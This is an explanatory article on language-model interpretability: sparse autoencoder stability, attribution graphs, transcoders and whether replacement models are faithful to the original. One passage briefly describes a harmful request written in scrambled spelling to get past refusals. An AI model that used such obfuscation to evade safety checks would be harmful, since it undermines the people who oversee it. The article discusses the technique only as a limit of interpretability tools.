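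Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable features because those are rarely active. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels but only 11 percent of the labels for stable features.

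Even the unstable features together covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. In the same way, one person can describe a position in a city by how far north and east it is, and another by how far northeast and southeast. Both descriptions are correct, so neither pair of directions is the only right one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) similarly found that SAEs with different seeds gave nearly identical results when researchers used their overall properties instead of individual features.

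Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the randomization test. Many features reappeared across seeds in a trained GPT-2, but the share that did so fell sharply when the model's weights were random, even though labels could still score highly. Checking stability can therefore reveal a failure that label scores don't show, at least in this small model.

Unfortunately, the features that look most important can be the least stable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they ablated each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was again the dominant direction. Suppose an activation is (10, 0). An SAE can reproduce it in two ways:

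- one feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 10
- two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25.

In the second case, the 0.6 and the −0.6 cancel. Ablating the second feature leaves (5, 3.75), which has a component that the original activation lacked. The model's predictions may get much worse, which makes the feature look important, but the damage comes from upsetting the cancellation. In the four models where the researchers tested this, removing only the component outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage.

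TopK training doesn't favor either solution, so each seed can produce a different set of features that cancel. A penalty on total strength favors the single feature, which has a total of 10, compared with 12.5 for the canceling features. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared across seeds from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training without the dominant direction raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models.

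This is compatible with the finding that stable features contribute the most. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, more important features were slightly more likely to reappear overall, and the reversal mainly affected the top-ranked features, which are the ones researchers usually examine. The Gemma 2 models, which have a weaker dominant direction, didn't show the reversal.

Seed dependence therefore undermines the claim that an autoencoder's 131,000 features are the model's features, since training the autoencoder again with a different seed produces a different set. A claim that adding a particular direction makes the model write about law can still be true even if nobody finds that direction again, because anyone can test it on the original model.

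### Active features and influential features

Researchers often choose which features to test by finding ones whose activity correlates with some behavior. This can mislead them the same way correlated inputs misled ProPublica. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Turkey will correlate with the answer "Turkish", even if later layers don't use it.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after their main analysis, but it illustrates their broader results.

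In general, data on which features accompany a behavior provably can't determine what an intervention would do. Ordinary prompts only show how the output varies across the combinations of activations they produce. An ablation or a steering edit can create a combination that none of those prompts produced, and two models with the same activations and outputs on the prompts could then react in opposite ways.

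The researchers then tested how well they could predict the effects of ablating single features in four model-SAE pairs. Gradient-based predictions were right about whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases where the ablation had an effect. A linear probe, which learns to predict the answer's likelihood from the feature's activity, got the direction right in only 17 to 35 percent. This is worse than random guessing, probably in part because the probe reads only the last token and so predicts no change for a feature that acts only at earlier tokens.

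This criticism applies more to how people select features than to SAEs. Anyone with the weights can compute the gradients with one backward pass through the model per prompt. The gradients give only an approximation, which becomes less reliable for larger changes.

More elaborate attribution methods don't automatically solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) calculated Shapley values for SAE features instead of words. They trained a small classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2 Small's features, and used three attribution methods to score how much each feature mattered to the classifier. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured whether it became more likely to write "wonderful" or "awful".

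For one type of classifier, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the actual effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings also did not reliably indicate the direction of the effects. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that any of them was right. The methods identified the affected features fairly well when the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, scoring 0.79 where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers instead deleted the sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52.

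Part of the mismatch may arise because the Shapley values explained the classifier, which is another surrogate, while the interventions tested GPT-2. The classifier could rely on features that GPT-2 does not use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful". An attribution method applied directly to GPT-2's output might match the intervention results more closely.

Even an intervention needs a comparison, because changing almost any feature has some effect. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* reports such a comparison for a small network that forecasts the volatility of a stock-market fund. The usual SAE analysis found five families of concepts that reappeared across seeds, including interest rates and the price level. The researchers then replaced each feature's value with one from another input, and did the same to randomly chosen features for comparison. Only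 one family had a larger effect than the random features.

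## What does an attribution graph show, and what does it leave out?

A correctly labeled feature that affects the output is still only one step in a computation. The label doesn't show what activated the feature or what happens between it and the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram that connects features to show those steps. They developed it at Anthropic, using an 18-layer research model and a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

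### A sparse copy of the MLP blocks

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activation it reads, a transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can take the block's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

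ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, and a(k) lists the strengths of the features at that layer. ŷ(l) is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer l, and D(k→l) contains the directions that features from layer k add to that prediction. Training uses the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder, with errors summed over all layers.

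The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention blocks. Its errors build up because a wrong prediction at one layer changes the input to the next. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same most likely token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still cites this figure.

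Ordinary text has many easier tokens, but mismatches still add up over a long answer, so the replacement model is not a substitute for the original.

### Making the copy exact for one prompt

Researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales activations (normalization).
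2. They hold both fixed at the recorded values.
3. They replace the output of each MLP block with the transcoder's prediction.
4. They add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the true output minus the prediction.

The corrected model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. This follows from how the researchers define the error, as with the residual in Steerling-8B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the method on Qwen-3 models, points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

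With attention and normalization fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is a weight:

w(s→t) = Σ d(s, l)ᵀ J(l) e(t).

The sum runs over each layer l from the source's layer to the one before the target's. The source adds the direction d(s, l) at layer l, and the target reads the direction e(t). The matrix J(l) describes how the frozen attention and residual connections carry information from the source to the target. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its score before JumpReLU applies the threshold.

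In this invented example, the target is a feature that makes the token "DAG" more likely:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for tokens starting with "DA" | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Feature for "G" in the last place | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Feature for being inside an acronym | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error terms | | | −0.6 |
| Score of the target | | | 4.8 |

If the threshold is 1, the target is active with strength 4.8. Ablating the first source would lower the score to 1.2, so the graph predicts that the target would stay active, but only weakly.

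A full graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph by keeping the nodes that most influence the output. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by about 20%.

### How a model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model had to work out the letters. It also had to combine them before writing anything, because "DAG" is a single token in its vocabulary.

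The graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that make the word's first letter more likely in the correct position. The features for D and A also activate features for tokens that start with "DA", and these support a group of features for "DAG". Other features activate inside an acronym that already has an N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

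They tested these paths by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model, again with attention held fixed. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as the graph predicted. Reversing the one feature for A in second place had little effect on the output until they made the change five times larger.

The first step in each path is a weak test of the graph. An edge from "Digital" to a feature for D already measures how that feature changes when the strength of "Digital" changes and attention stays fixed, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. The later effects, on "DA" and then on "DAG", are a stronger test of the graph's predictions.

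The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. Claude describes its own arithmetic differently. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

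### How much of the computation is in the graph?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on unexplained error terms. For both scores, they first take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights.

Suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from error terms, and that feature gets 75 percent of its input from tokens and 25 percent from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt:

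0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the explained share of each node's inputs, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 ≈ 0.78.

One of the published example graphs, for a prompt that ends in "telephone", has almost the same replacement score (0.61) and completeness score (0.80). A graph of the same prompt built from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. So even in the better graph, 39 percent of the influence started in error terms.

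These scores describe the graph and don't show whether the original model works the same way. To check this, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the graphs identify features that influence each other, but the test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative. Part of the agreement is also probably built in, for the same reason that direct edges almost always pass their tests.

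In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how their activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees between them. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the shifts, and larger transcoders did no better. They suspect that the frozen normalization partly causes the errors in size.

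The graphs are therefore more reliable about nearby effects than about long chains of steps. The case studies look more successful, partly because their tests were easier. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and only checked whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

### When attention does the important work

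Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another, which is sometimes the only interesting part. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token instead of another. It probably did so because the token followed an earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in much smaller models with older methods.

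Haiku correctly chose B when asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer to features for the letter B but didn't show how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to both prompts. Before an attention block turns its scores into weights, each score is a product of the activations at two positions. If both activations are sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

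score = Σ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

The feature at the position that receives information has strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, and the feature at the position that supplies it has strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ. M contains the weights of one attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs to rank, but a few kinds of pair often stand out.

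For the "Sally" prompt, some of the important heads responded to any name, and specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the inputs to these heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. For the question about the war, the heads attended to the option where a "correct answer" feature was active. Error terms hid most of what had activated that feature, so the graph still didn't fully explain how the model identified the date.

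The extended graphs also contradicted one of the researchers' guesses. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and the researchers had expected it to recall a banana's color first and then compare the two colors. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads responded when the stated color suited a banana, and others when it didn't. Swapping the features for yellow and red at the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". A method that only produced plausible stories would be unlikely to overturn its users' expectations.

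For this version, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer, because cross-layer transcoders allow too many routes through attention heads to trace each one in practice. With this change, effects that pass through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the edges may describe only very small changes around one prompt. The method also explains each attention score separately, even though positions compete for attention.

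Other researchers replace the attention blocks too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a sparse substitute for attention and used it with transcoders to trace copying of the "Aunt Sally" kind in a two-layer model. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released components of this type for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the resulting graphs, which have separate nodes for attention and list the feature pairs behind each of these nodes.

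Another approach changes the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 with a model trained to use sparse attention. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions were needed to explain 90 percent of the influence along a graph's edges. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but they explain the retrained model rather than the original.

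Despite these methods, researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Other gaps in the graph

Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing stops wherever one of them dominates. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This seriously limits the use of graphs to investigate attacks, because attackers often write unusual prompts.

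The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people turn them off. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires including features that are missing from the graph. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when someone already has a suitable comparison in mind, but there are millions of other inactive features.

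Finally, people decide what the finished diagram looks like. The acronym prompt activated three features for "digital" that differed in context or capitalization, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered. They tried automatic grouping, but no method was good enough for all their purposes. Grouping is often needed. In 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active every time.

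The simplified diagrams also leave out parts that the researchers consider boring, such as features for "this is a math problem". The researchers deliberately didn't measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply only to the larger graphs that the diagrams simplify. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit.

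### Replications on open models

Anthropic hasn't published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat its case studies of the model, though they can use the same method on other models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that builds and tests attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then compared their results in a joint review, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They had reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense but had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret. The method therefore works outside Anthropic's own systems, although Anthropic took part in much of the work and the smaller models had simpler behavior to explain.

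Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is especially useful because it studies a mechanism that earlier research had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should complete the year with a number greater than 11. The earlier research had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year.

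Goodfire's graph contained features with a similar role, and finding them did not require the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But the graph showed only relevant parts of the computation, not the simple rule. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer 18 mostly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, and a third favored small numbers, which is the wrong direction. The researchers had selected the features from a single prompt, and they suggest that combining several prompts might give a cleaner result.

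Lindsey and colleagues describe the same limitation more generally. A graph shows how the model computed a particular sum, such as 57 + 39, but not its general method for addition. There is evidence that some models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a form of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show something closer to a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits.

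The review also found that making a replacement model's outputs closer to the original's doesn't necessarily make its graphs more complete. In one GPT-2 experiment, extra training reduced the difference between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Reconstruction remains a problem in recent work. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The transcoders can use more active features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, instead of the same number in every layer. The method did better than the alternatives tested, but still left 27 percent of the variance unexplained. Over 100 prompts, the average completeness score was 0.902, meaning that most of the input to an important node comes from known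 sources. But the average replacement score was 0.617, so over a third of the influence still can't be traced back to the prompt.

### Old criticisms, new graphs

Attribution graphs address Rudin's complaint about saliency maps better than any token attribution can. In the acronym example, a heat map could highlight "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The graph also gives researchers a testable hypothesis about how the model combines the words' first letters.

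Attribution graphs can also be tested by intervening on the original model, whereas ProPublica could only compare a surrogate with existing COMPAS scores. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses a graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, in which features for Texas become active before the answer, "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced these features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Because this tests the transcoder's features on the original model, a badly mistaken transcoder's predictions would tend to fail.

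The agreement between the two models before any intervention is much weaker evidence. Rudin worried about a surrogate that matches a black box 90 percent of the time. A local replacement model matches 100 percent of the time on its one prompt, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match doesn't show whether the features are right.

The graph still describes a second model, which may reach the same answer as the original through different steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all made of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these steps into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but could hide steps that the original model takes.

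Researchers can avoid the second model by building graphs from the original model's neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) did this for Gemma 3 27B and found neurons related to distress and apology. A graph with every neuron leaves nothing out, so its replacement score is 1.0, but it would be too large to read. When only 10 to 100 units could be active, Google's published transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. So switching to neurons doesn't always make a graph less complete, but single neurons are often harder to label.

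## Can a replacement model reach the same output by a different route?

ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS may have used race where the original used age. A transcoder could make the same kind of mistake, matching a layer's outputs while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes this as a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires a replacement model to reach its outputs by the same steps as the original. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, because two programs can sort a list into the same order using different methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an explanation of the replacement model holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful.

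Olah thinks the risk is lower with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE only describes an activation as a sum of directions. If the sum is accurate and the features are readable, the description is valid, even if it doesn't help anyone understand what the next layer does. A transcoder also implies something about how a layer turns its input into its output. It could have readable features and little error on ordinary text, yet use a different method from the original layer and go wrong on unusual text.

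In practice, transcoders may still find the right directions more often than SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose true output directions the researchers knew. The average cosine similarity with those directions was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

Olah also notes that a transcoder's method can't differ very much from the original model's, because it has to match the original after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But he found that there is still some room for a different method within a single layer.

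### A feature that memorizes

Olah's original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the first neuron handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. In the training lists, some numbers are zero and the others are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learns almost exactly the same neurons as the original.

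Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributes

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b).

Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, and training determines λ and b. The feature activates on p and outputs p. The original network has no similar feature and treats p like any other list.

The extra feature is worthwhile because p now activates one feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that such features form when the frequency of the list multiplied by the strength of the penalty is high enough.

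In Olah's experiment, the ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed so that they no longer activated on p. An invented example shows the damage this change can do. Suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and each list has three non-negative numbers, so the correct output equals the input. The feature for x₁ could then compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with matching formulas for x₂ and x₃.

| Input | Correct output | Active feature | Transcoder's output |
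|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | The feature for x₁ | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | The memorizing feature | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) |

If lists like the last one are rare, the average error stays low.

Language models probably memorize some passages, and a faithful transcoder needs features for them. So when researchers find a memorizing feature, they still have to work out whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

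### Comparing responses to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a grid of numbers that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the invented example, raising the first number of (1, 1, 1) to 1.1 changes the original's output to (1.1, 1, 1). The transcoder's output becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because the memorizing feature always raises all three numbers together. The two models agree at (1, 1, 1), but their Jacobians there are different:

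| | Effect of x₁ on (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Transcoder | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two grids to the training loss:

‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖².

The difference in the example is 6, because six entries differ by 1. The full grid for a real layer would have millions of entries, so Olah compares how the two models respond to small changes in random directions, which takes much less computation and gives the same result on average. In his experiment, this removed the memorizing feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

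Olah describes these results as very preliminary and mentions two problems. The first is that a transcoder could add features with large weights that are barely active, which would bring its Jacobian closer to the layer's while barely reducing sparsity. The second is that a perfect match may be undesirable. If a real feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian contains small side effects from those other roles, and there is no reason to copy them. A Jacobian also describes only the effects of tiny changes, while ablating a feature can be a large change.

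In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues later compared Jacobians in an 18-layer language model. Larger transcoders seemed to match the original model's Jacobian less well, which is worrying because they usually reconstruct a layer's output better. Part of the problem is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer has no such limit. Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing features with units that each apply a small linear transformation. These matched the Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active units, but some were hard to interpret.

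*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B and got about 0.3. Almost all of it came from features that closely resembled a single neuron in the original. The other features alone reached only about 0.05. In the invented example, the similarity at (1, 1, 1) is 0.58 even though the transcoder uses the wrong method there, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because, with superposition, even a good transcoder for a real model shouldn't reach 1. The Jacobian comparison also covers only very small changes. But in a separate test on addition, ablating neuron-like features cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, and no other features had strong effects. People use transcoders largely to find features that single neurons don't provide, and those features did worst.

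### Skipping a step

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in more ways than a single-layer one. It has to match every MLP block's output, but it can predict a later block's output from an earlier block's input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which Georg Lange and colleagues first posted in February 2026, shows the consequences in a network whose steps the researchers set by hand.

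The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if they are the same. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

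i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

Suppose that a and d are true and b and c are false. Then

e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1

f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0

g = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0

h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1

i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1,

so the answer is true. If d were false as well, h would be 0, which would make i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a pair of single-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both versions reproduced the network perfectly. The second single-layer transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the original network does. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer and instead used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of these each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four activated on cases where one of the XORs is false.

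For the input above, one feature activates on the whole combination of a, b, c and d, and sets e, h and i to 1. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, with no contribution from e or h.

An intervention can expose the mistake. Setting e and h to 0 just before the second layer reads them makes the original compute i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, which changes its answer to false. The transcoder predicts no change, because its feature reads only the original inputs. The intervention has to target the skipped step, because changing a, b, c or d and checking the answer would not reveal the mistake.

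### Why sparsity favors the shortcut

With TopK, which limits the number of active features, the lookup-table shortcut can produce the answer with one active feature in total, while computing it in two steps takes at least one in each layer.

Cross-layer transcoders that use JumpReLU, as Anthropic's do, pay a penalty that also depends on how much a feature writes. Training joins all of a feature's output vectors end to end and measures the length of the result. If a feature with strength 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, it costs

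√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

Two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2. For 16 layers, the penalty is 4 for one feature that writes to all of them and 16 for separate features that each write to one. Once an early feature is active, letting it also write to later layers therefore adds little to the penalty.

Lookup tables become impractical when there are many possible inputs. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the answer would be true for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a table would need a feature for each, while the step-by-step method would need only 21 neurons. This growth in table size limits how far the example applies to language models, which receive an enormous variety of text. But a table can still be worthwhile for inputs that appear often, like the repeated list in Olah's experiment.

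### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true steps of a language model in enough detail to repeat this test, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They trained cross-layer and single-layer transcoders on GPT-2. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the single-layer transcoders.

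They then built attribution graphs for dozens of prompts to Gemma 2 2B. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer came from features in the first two layers. In the single-layer graphs, every layer contributed a similar amount. Different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so other differences between them may partly explain the contrast. Cross-layer transcoders are also meant to merge repeated features into earlier ones, so some shift toward the early layers would be expected even from faithful ones.

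The most concrete evidence comes from the MIT software license, which Gemma has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer graph shows two groups of features that support this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in general. Suppressing the second group made the model predict "selling" instead. It had a similar effect on a made-up license, so the features don't depend on memorized text.

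The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features. It suggested that the model only looks up the memorized word, while the single-layer graph suggested that it combines memory with general grammar. These accounts imply different behavior on a new license. Changing the verb features changed Gemma's output, which favors the account with grammar, but the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right about this prompt.

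Newer results from Qwen show a much weaker shift toward early layers than those from GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues gave their Qwen transcoder 360 active features to distribute over 36 layers, an average of ten each. The third layer had 13.8, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had 0.9. This fits the theory that early features do the work of later ones. But the number peaked at 14.4 in the 16th layer, near the middle, where reconstruction is hardest.

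*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked at two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. It could also mean that the model computes some features with many neurons over several layers, which is what cross-layer transcoders were designed to capture.

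### Does a shortcut matter if the answer is right?

One reader of the original post about the Boolean network objected that faithfulness matters only if the transcoder makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing numbers other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be useful but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school, and no input would reveal the difference.

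Another reader pointed out that a one-layer network could solve the whole task, and asked whether the missing step mattered. Lange replied that the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to show how the original solved the task, not to reconstruct its outputs perfectly. This reply is convincing for anyone who plans to intervene on the model, because the lookup table gets all 16 answers right but gives the wrong prediction when someone removes e and h.

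The same reader thought the license example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange said the example was meant to show such an omission, because the penalty makes cross-layer transcoders systematically miss features like this one.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the problem itself. Lange and colleagues had suggested adding up the lengths of a feature's output vectors separately, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is 2 instead of 1.41. A commenter reported trying this on a Qwen 3 model and seeing little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. The experiment was informal, and the change only removes the reduced penalty for writing to several layers. One feature that writes to two layers is still penalized no more than two separate features. Another suggestion, which the researchers had not tested,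 is to let each feature write only to the next few layers.

### When an intervention changes the active features

A graph can also go wrong because it omits features that an intervention activates. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies graphs that connect TopK SAEs at neighboring layers. Such a graph normally keeps the set of active features fixed after an intervention and predicts only how their strengths change.

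In the earlier example of an SAE with three features, the activation (2, 4) gave A, B and C scores of 2, 4 and 4.4, so only C was active. If ablating a feature in the previous layer changes this activation to (1, 4.2), the scores become 1, 4.2 and 3.96, so B is active instead. A standard graph predicts that C will weaken from 4.4 to 3.96, but C actually drops to zero and B rises from zero to 4.2.

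Li found that in five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, ablating one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. The features that turned on or off accounted for most of the total change in feature strengths.

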